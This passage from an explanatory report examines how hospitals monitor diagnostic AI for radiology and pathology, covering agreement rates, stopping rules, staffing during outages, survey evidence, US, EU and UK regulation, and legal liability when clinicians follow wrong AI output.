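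Hospitals that use the same product could pool their samples to get an answer sooner. The Royal College of Radiologists encourages departments to share audit results and runs a registry that helps them find others with the same tool. Pooling works for finding a fault in the product, but it could hide a problem with one hospital's scanner.

### What agreement rates can and cannot reveal

Agreement rates are easy to collect because the hospital needs only the AI's output and the signed report, but they are poor at revealing missed cancers where cancer is rare. If radiologists were always right, the example screening tool would disagree with them on 997 of 10,000 mammograms. If its sensitivity fell from 95% to 85%, it would miss nine cancers instead of three, but the disagreements would rise only to 1,003, a change too small to notice.

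In the prostate service, the same fall would raise disagreement from 7% to 13% if pathologists still searched the cleared slides properly. If they had stopped doing so, the rate would hardly change.

An agreement rate, like an override rate, doesn't show whether the AI or the clinician was right. In *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, a study of software used in Moscow, 33 users sent 8,406 responses and agreed with the AI in 79.2% of them. The rest could reflect mistakes by the software, the radiologists or both.

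The rate is more useful if the hospital can compare it with a figure from silent running. Suppose clinicians and the AI agreed on 90% of cases when the output was hidden and 97% once it was visible. The seven-point difference would be a rough measure of the AI's influence on reports. Specialists could then review a sample of flagged and cleared cases from both periods to find out whether that influence mostly corrected or added mistakes.

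The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry compares AI results with diagnoses that a language model extracts from radiologists' reports. A hospital can compare its figures with national ones, which should help it spot a local fault. But if radiologists across the country follow the AI's mistakes, their reports will agree with it, and the comparison won't reveal the problem.

Incident reports have a similar gap. *MDEF-AI* argues that if a clinician misses a disease after the AI raised no alert, the record shows an ordinary clinician oversight and doesn't mention the AI. A hospital could partly fix this by storing the AI's output and version number with every report and asking on the incident form what the AI had shown.

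### Faults that monitoring has caught

The Mayo Clinic has published some findings from its monitoring of 17 algorithms, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Most outline organs, take measurements or improve images, so they are not closely comparable to a cancer detector. IT staff receive automated alerts about failures as they happen, the team reviews usage every week, and each algorithm has an annual review that includes users' opinions.

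The team noticed from the weekly counts that two algorithms had stopped running. One stopped because staff had changed the label on a type of MRI scan, so the hospital's system no longer sent those scans to the software. The other stopped because of changes to the hospital's computer systems, and the team retired it since a similar algorithm was already available.

A third algorithm, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, failed more and more often during 2024. The median turnaround for a finished outline was 19 minutes when the software worked and 44 minutes when it failed and specialists had to start from scratch. Individual fault reports seemed unrelated, but the annual review found that very large images and very thin slices, mostly from a new type of CT scanner, caused the failures. The team stopped sending those images to the software, which had sometimes run for over an hour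 before failing.

Before this monitoring began in 2024, radiologists were often the ones who reported missing results. The programme helped, but the published examples are mostly cases where a tool failed to run, which are easy to count. Cook and colleagues don't report that monitoring caught a decline in diagnostic accuracy. Errors are easier to measure for three outlining tools, because specialists correct the outline and the correction shows how far off the AI was, but a tool that clears a slide gets no such correction.

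The Royal College of Radiologists' guidance describes two examples of wrong output after an update. At one breast screening site, an upgrade to the mammography system tripled the share of women whom the AI would recall, to nearly 50%. Recalibrating the AI's threshold solved the problem. In the second example, the old and new versions of software that measures lung nodules disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases. For about 20% of patients, the difference in measured size was large enough to change their follow-up.

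Any department could catch such changes by running the old and new versions on the same stored cases before an update goes live. This doesn't work for a new scanner, because the stored images come from the old one. A pathology laboratory can scan the same 150 cancers on both machines because it keeps the glass slides, but a radiology department can't easily repeat X-rays on former patients.

### Set a rule for stopping

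Under the College's 2024 guidance, departments should agree beforehand how they will handle a serious safety concern, and should stop using the product until a fix is available. Hospitals should also define stop rules under the American College of Radiology's 2026 standard for imaging AI. The British college suggests that a rise in disagreement or a fall in sensitivity could lead to extra sampling or temporary suspension, but it leaves the limits to each hospital.

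It gives one example, in which disagreement over collapsed lungs rises from 3% to 8% between two audits and prompts a review. Whether that is alarming depends on the size of the audits. A rise from three to eight disagreements in audits of 100 cases each could easily be chance, but a rise from 12 to 32 in audits of 400 almost certainly isn't.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A hospital that tests four separate batches of cases a year, with a 5% false-alarm rate per test, has a 19% chance of at least one false alarm that year. It should therefore investigate an alarm from routine statistics rather than end the contract. A sudden change, such as a recall rate that triples overnight, justifies acting the same day.

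While staff investigate, the hospital could return the tool to silent running. Clinicians would no longer see doubtful advice, but the software would keep producing the data needed to find the fault. The Royal College of Radiologists wants one named person to be responsible for monitoring and to report regularly to the clinical director. It would make sense to let that person hide the output without waiting for a committee.

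Managers will hesitate to use a stopping rule if the department can't cope without the software, so the rule depends on staffing.

### Time for checking, and staff for outages

Guidance on protected time mostly concerns the people who run the project. The Royal College of Radiologists asks hospitals to give them enough time and funding, and the Royal College of Pathologists' *House of Lords Science & Technology Committee consultation* (2026) asks for protected time to train clinicians. Clinicians also need time to check the AI's output on each case, and they can easily lose that time if their quota rises.

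Suppose a radiologist reads 42 scans in a seven-hour day, at ten minutes each. The AI's supplier promises to cut reading time by 10%, so the manager raises the quota to 46. If the AI cuts reading time by only 5%, the 46 scans take 437 minutes, 17 more than the day allows. The easiest way to make up that time is to search images the AI hasn't flagged less carefully.

Under a safer rule, the hospital would keep the quota unchanged for about the first six months, measure the minutes spent per case, including checking, and then use only part of any time saved for extra cases. None of the studies described here tested such a rule. Its main drawback would be a delay in the extra output, and the hospital would learn whether the time saving was real.

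Hospitals can also overestimate how much staff time AI will save across a department. A participant in a workshop run by Health Innovation Oxford and Thames Valley and the Centre for Personalised Medicine objected to headlines about saving 40% of a workforce when reading images is only 20% of its work. On those figures, cutting reading time by 40% would save 8% of staff time. Participants also wanted the costs of licences, quality assurance and upgrades counted, which would reduce the saving further.

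An outage creates more extra work than the percentage saved suggests:

extra capacity needed = saving ÷ (1 − saving)

A department that saves 10% of its reading time needs 11% more capacity when the software fails, which overtime can cover for a while. With a 44% saving, as in MASAI's readings, it would need nearly 80% more. The hospital should therefore decide how much of the saving it can safely turn into staff cuts, which cases can wait during an outage and who will come in to read the others.

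A hospital can lose its AI supplier. *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring* studied software that outlines organs before radiotherapy in eight NHS departments. Several had to change products after the company Mirada left the market. The investigators wanted to compare each department with and without AI, but found that it wasn't feasible for those using AI to return to manual outlining. They don't say how those departments would manage during a long outage.

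### How many hospitals do these things?

The best figures come from a US government survey, reported in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). They are for hospitals that used software in 2024 to predict risks from electronic health records, and they don't cover image analysis.

| | At least some models | All or most models |
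|---|---|---|
| Checked accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Checked for bias | 74% | 57% |
| Evaluated or monitored after introduction | 79% | 58% |

These figures probably overstate how well hospitals check their AI. Only 51% of hospitals responded, and they reported on their own practice, usually through the chief information officer. The survey didn't measure how thorough the checks were, so a hospital that looked at its software once a year could count as monitoring it. Most of the remaining respondents answered "don't know" rather than "no", including 18% on the question about monitoring after introduction. A hospital whose senior IT staff don't know whether anyone monitors its AI probably doesn't have a working stopping rule.

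Evidence from radiology is less encouraging. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) cites a 2022 survey in which 58.4% of 185 respondents did not compare the AI's accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis. Chow and colleagues interviewed 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe in 2024. Most of their AI projects were not yet in full clinical use. They most often monitored AI by comparing its old results with reports by hand, and a lack of time and staff was among the biggest difficulties. Of the six radiotherapy departments using AI in the NHS study, only two reported auditing how they worked with it.

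None of these surveys reports how many pathology laboratories first run an AI silently, without showing its results to pathologists, read a sample of the cases it clears, or have a rule for when to stop using it. Nathan Silberman, lead author of the Digital Pathology Association's guidance on AI, told The Pathologist that many organisations are introducing these tools without consistent guidance on validation or monitoring.

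## What do regulators require, and who answers for a mistake?

The United States and the European Union both have rules that address automation bias. As of December 2026, neither rule covers AI that reads pathology slides, because the American one excludes software that analyses images and the European one doesn't yet apply to medical devices. Regulators mainly decide whether a company may sell a diagnostic product, while hospitals largely decide how fast clinicians work with it.

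### United States: when is decision support a medical device?

In 2016, Congress took some decision support software out of the legal definition of a medical device, and so out of the FDA's control. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), in a version dated 29 January, explains the four conditions that such software must meet:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
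2. It works with medical information, such as the patient's record or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing that person's judgement.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, and so need not rely primarily on it.

The conditions are law, while the FDA's explanation of them is non-binding guidance.

The FDA counts pathology images as medical images, so software that reads slides is a device no matter how well it explains its results. In one FDA example, the agency will not enforce the device rules against a program that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft report with a specific diagnosis. If the same program also finds the abnormalities in the image, the FDA will regulate it as a device.

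Image software already fails the first condition, so the fourth matters only for software that works from text, such as a language model that suggests diagnoses from symptoms and laboratory results. The FDA recommends that the company describe in plain language what the software is for, what information it needs, and how the company developed and tested it. The output should also flag missing or unexpected patient data.

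Some of this helps a doctor decide whether to trust the product in general, which is different from checking one diagnosis. A doctor may know that a model did well in a clinical study without knowing why it suggested sarcoidosis for her patient. The FDA recommends explaining how the software applied its logic to the patient, but *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) concludes that the agency now expects less detailed disclosure than before.

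### What the FDA means by "time-critical"

Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), software for time-critical decisions did not meet the third condition, because a clinician who must act urgently has too little time to consider other information and is more likely to over-rely on the software's advice. The 2026 version keeps this reasoning but moves it to the fourth condition. Gonzalez and Newberger think the move changes nothing in practice, since such software already counted as a device.

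The more important revision concerns software that gives a single answer. In 2022, the FDA treated such software as a device, arguing that one specific recommendation encourages automation bias more than a list of options does. It now says it will not enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It takes the same approach to some risk scores. An experiment by Spitzer and colleagues casts doubt on the 2022 argument for lists. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses far more often when GPT-4 gave a list of five than when it gave only one.

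"Time-critical" refers to the urgency of the medical decision, not the clinician's workload. Software that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours remains a device, while software that predicts long-term risk from ordinary test results may not face enforcement. A prostate biopsy report due next week is not time-critical in this sense, even if the pathologist has only two minutes for it. In one example of acceptable software, the FDA assumes the professional has "sufficient time and training", but nobody has to check that assumption against a real clinic's workload.

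Software that fails the test counts as a device, and the company must meet the FDA's requirements, but the FDA still does not tell hospitals how long a clinician must spend on each case.

Industry lawyers think the FDA has already gone too far. BioWorld's *Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software* reports regulatory lawyer Brad Thompson's objection that Congress never mentioned time-critical decisions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) adds that doctors make urgent decisions all the time, and that the FDA supports its concern with a single 2004 article published by an aeronautics institute. In newer research, Swaroop and colleagues' volunteers agreed with flawed advice more often under a timer, but other experiments found no such rise, so the evidence only partly supports the FDA's flat statement that urgency increases automation bias.

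### European Union: an oversight duty that has not started

Under EU law, software that reads scans is a medical device, and software that reads tissue slides is an in vitro diagnostic device, a category for products that examine samples taken from the body. The manufacturer of either must show that the product is safe and performs as intended. For all but the lowest-risk software, an independent certification company (a notified body) checks the evidence before sale. Products for diagnosing cancer from samples fall in class C, the second highest of four risk classes.

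The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, adds duties for "high-risk" systems. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, these include AI devices above the lowest risk class, so a cancer detector for pathology qualifies.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. *EU AI Act human oversight*, an online guide, lists five things the design must enable the person overseeing the system to do: understand its capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias (a term the Article uses), interpret its output correctly, disregard the output, and stop the system.

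Awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy, since planted errors misled even the trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) object that the Act focuses on the system's provider and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The provider can't shorten a hospital's worklist, for example, even if it puts a warning on the screen.

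The hospital has its own duty under Article 26 to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. This duty does not explicitly mention time for oversight, although a court could perhaps read "support" to include it.

The European Union's rules for high-risk AI do not yet bind hospitals or device companies. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, sets 2 August 2028 as the start date for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* gives the previous date as 2 August 2027. The rules apply earlier, from 2 December 2027, to high-risk systems outside regulated products, such as those used in employment.

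A product already on the market in August 2028 will be exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, so it will matter whether a public hospital counts as a public authority. The exemption also gives companies a reason to keep an old model when they could replace it with a better one.

One duty that does apply now is in Article 4, which covers AI literacy, meaning that staff understand the AI they work with. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that, since the July amendments, employers must take measures to support literacy but do not have to guarantee any particular level of it.

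Article 14 may never apply directly to diagnostic AI. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the Act would apply only to a limited extent. The July amendments did not adopt this change, but a separate reform of the device rules also included it. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026), a Spanish news report of 25 November, said the European Parliament would vote on that reform in December.

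Certification bodies disagree about how much taking medical devices out of the AI Act would matter. The German TÜV association warns against it in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026). Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies, argues in *Artificial intelligence Council Parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that developers would have faced the same requirements either way, because legislators would have written them into the device rules. That depends on legislators copying the oversight duty into those rules.

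### United Kingdom: device rules, safety standards and reform

The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 cover diagnostic software in Great Britain, where the AI Act doesn't apply. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the regulations and still accepts many devices based on their European approval.

England also has two clinical safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. Both require a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician, and a log of the ways the software could harm patients and the measures taken against each.

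DCB0160 is probably the British rule that comes closest to addressing haste. A hospital could log "pathologist accepts a wrong output because the list is too long" as a hazard and respond by limiting cases per session. But the standard sets out a process for managing hazards, and hospitals choose the measures, so another hospital could respond to the same hazard with a training video.

The government is considering reform. The MHRA set up an expert commission, whose call for evidence drew 761 responses. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient. People who answer such calls tend to have strong views, so the figure is weak evidence of what clinicians in general think.

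The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare published its *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* on 10 September 2026. The commission wants new tools to enter use in stages under continuous monitoring, and suggests stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, according to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026). Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* compares the staged approval to learner drivers' plates. These recommendations to government have no legal force.

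### One wrong percentage, three possible defendants

Suppose a pathologist in an English hospital has 40 cases to sign before she goes home. One is a lung cancer sample that needs a genetic test. The software puts the tumour cell percentage at 35%, but the true figure is 15%. Without the software, she would have estimated 20%. She doesn't open the display that shows how the software classified each cell, and she reports 30%. The laboratory finds no mutation, and because 30% is above its minimum of 25%, it adds no warning to the result. The patient has chemotherapy instead of a targeted drug, and eight months later a second biopsy reveals the mutation.

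The pathologist signed the report, so a claim would start with her decision. An English court would ask whether a responsible body of pathologists would have done the same, and whether that practice has a logical basis. Her workload would help explain the mistake but would not usually excuse it.

The patient would still have to prove that a careful pathologist would probably have got it right, which is hard because pathologists often overestimate the percentage without AI too. If the hospital had used a second read, the pathologist's locked estimate of 20% would be on file, and the patient's lawyer could use it to show that the AI changed a correct judgement. Without that record, nobody could tell whether it had. Second reads help the hospital learn from mistakes but also make them easier to prove, so some clinicians may be reluctant to use them.

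The hospital would normally pay, since an employer answers for the negligence of its staff. It could also be at fault itself if it raised the quota when it bought the software, skipped the test on local cases, or recorded haste as a hazard and did nothing about it. The patient would have to show that the failure made a difference. Two more minutes might have been enough for the pathologist to open the display and see tumour-coloured dots on immune cells, but not to count the cells.

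The manufacturer could face a claim for negligence or for a defective product. In Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defects without proof of carelessness, but lawyers still disagree about whether software supplied on its own is a "product". The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

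One wrong answer doesn't make software defective if the company never promised perfection. The patient would have a better case if the company knew that its model overestimated tumour cells in this kind of tissue and didn't warn hospitals. The company would reply that its instructions told the pathologist to check every figure. That reply would be less convincing if its salespeople had promised savings that the hospital could achieve only if pathologists stopped checking.

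The manufacturer can blame a mistake on the pathologist who signed the report, the pathologist can blame the hospital's quota, and the hospital can point to her professional duty to slow down when she needs to. Her name is on the report, but she probably has the least control over the number of cases or the design of the software.

### How AI changes blame

Malpractice claims in the United States often go before juries, so researchers have tested how the public assigns blame. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Bernstein, Baird and colleagues in which more than 1,300 people judged two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed a stroke patient's brain bleed. In the other, a radiologist had missed a chest abnormality, and the patient died after a delay in treatment. Participants read one of five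 versions, four of which involved AI.

They were more likely to blame the radiologist for missing an abnormality when the AI had detected it, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. When the AI had missed it too, the radiologist gained little protection, according to notes for the podcast Code & Cure. The pathologist's situation is closer to the second, so she could not expect much sympathy for having agreed with the software.

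These reactions give clinicians a reason to follow flags they doubt, as two of the Munich radiologists said they would. Most flags in breast screening are wrong, so a radiologist has to overrule them to do the job properly, but a lawsuit will concern the rare correct flag that was overruled.

Jurors were less severe when they learned the AI's error rates. Which rate they hear could matter as much as whether they hear one. For the example screening tool from the first section, a plaintiff's lawyer could truthfully say that it correctly clears 90% of healthy women, and the defence that about 95% of its flags are false alarms.

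Blame also depended on when the radiologist read the scan. In the follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people considered a brain bleed that the AI had flagged and the radiologist had dismissed. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that participants sided with the patient less often if the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result, rather than only afterwards. The injury was the same in both versions, so the participants were responding to signs of care.

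A second read could protect a hospital in court, even though experiments have produced conflicting results on whether it protects patients from wrong AI advice. A hurried clinician can also appear to have reviewed a case carefully without having done so.

Both experiments used short invented cases about radiology, and neither varied how long the radiologist had to look at the scan. Jurors who learned that the hospital allowed 90 seconds per scan might shift some of the blame to the hospital, but nobody tested this. In England, judges almost always decide negligence claims without a jury, so the results are a weaker guide there.

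### Does a human in the loop make the tool safe?

Companies and regulators often describe a tool as safe because there is a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves or rejects each output. How much this protects patients depends on how often the person notices a wrong output:

wrong outputs that reach a report = cases × share of outputs that are wrong × share of wrong outputs the clinician accepts

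The prostate tool from the first section is wrong in 700 of 10,000 cases. If pathologists at one service accept a tenth of the wrong outputs and those at another accept half, 70 errors reach reports at the first service and 350 at the second. Both services have a human in the loop, and the rules described here would not clearly distinguish between them.

| Rule | Does it apply to slide-reading AI in December 2026? | What it asks about the clinician | Minimum time to check |
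|---|---|---|---|
| US independent-review condition | No, since the software analyses images | Can review the basis for the advice | None, but software for urgent decisions fails |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No, August 2028 at the earliest | Can understand, question and overrule the output | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Yes | Receives support in learning about AI | None |
| English standard DCB0160 | Yes, in the NHS in England | Hospital manages the risks of use | None, but a hospital may set one |

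A pathologist who has 40 cases a day and needs two minutes to check each output will spend 80 minutes a day on checking. None of these rules requires the hospital to set aside that time.

Having a person review the AI's output is sometimes a safeguard, and the MASAI trial supports this for one arrangement with experienced readers. But in Taib and colleagues' experiment, NHS readers missed cancers that the software had failed to mark more often than they had without AI. A person's presence is therefore poor evidence of safety until someone has measured what that person catches at the pace the hospital expects.

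Some critics would shift the duty from the individual to the institution. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a proposal by Green (2022) that would require an institution to justify its use of an AI system and evaluate it, subject to democratic review. A hospital would have to publish evidence that its clinicians catch enough errors, instead of relying on their signatures. The proposal suits diagnostic AI well, since a single pathologist can't know what share of errors she catches.

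### Should rules set the pace?

One argument for leaving pace to professional judgement is that cases differ widely. An experienced pathologist may need five seconds for an obvious tumour, but half an hour, an extra stain and a colleague's opinion for a doubtful one. A minimum time per case would waste effort on obvious tumours and might come to be seen as enough for doubtful ones. As with workload caps, nobody knows where the safe limit lies, and slower reading delays other patients' diagnoses.

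The case for regulation is that clinicians often don't control their own pace, because a manager's quota or payment per scan sets it. The harm from missed cancers may not appear for years. Professional judgement helps with a difficult case but does little when the list is too long every day. A clinician who slows down on her own leaves more work for her colleagues, while a rule would bind the whole department and its competitors.

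Regulators have capped the pace of diagnostic work before. American laboratory rules allow a person who screens cervical smears by eye to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, over no less than eight hours, or 4.8 minutes a slide. Such a limit is easier to write for smears, where one slide is much like the next, than for the mixture of specimens a general pathologist receives.

A more practical rule would require companies to disclose how long clinicians spent per case in the studies that support the product, and require hospitals to record their own times. In PRAIM, radiologists averaged 39 seconds on mammograms that the software had tagged as normal. A screening unit could still allow 20 seconds, but it would have to produce its own evidence of safety, because PRAIM would no longer support that pace.

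Article 14 of the AI Act already allows a company to specify oversight measures for the hospital to carry out, and Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the instructions for use. If a company wrote a tested reading time into those instructions, following it would become part of the hospital's legal duty once the high-risk rules apply. Few companies will do so voluntarily, since a slower pace makes the product harder to sell, so a regulator would have to ask all of them at once. Recorded reading times would show a court whether the hospital had given the pathologist enough time to check, though they would not prove that the pathologist was paying attention.
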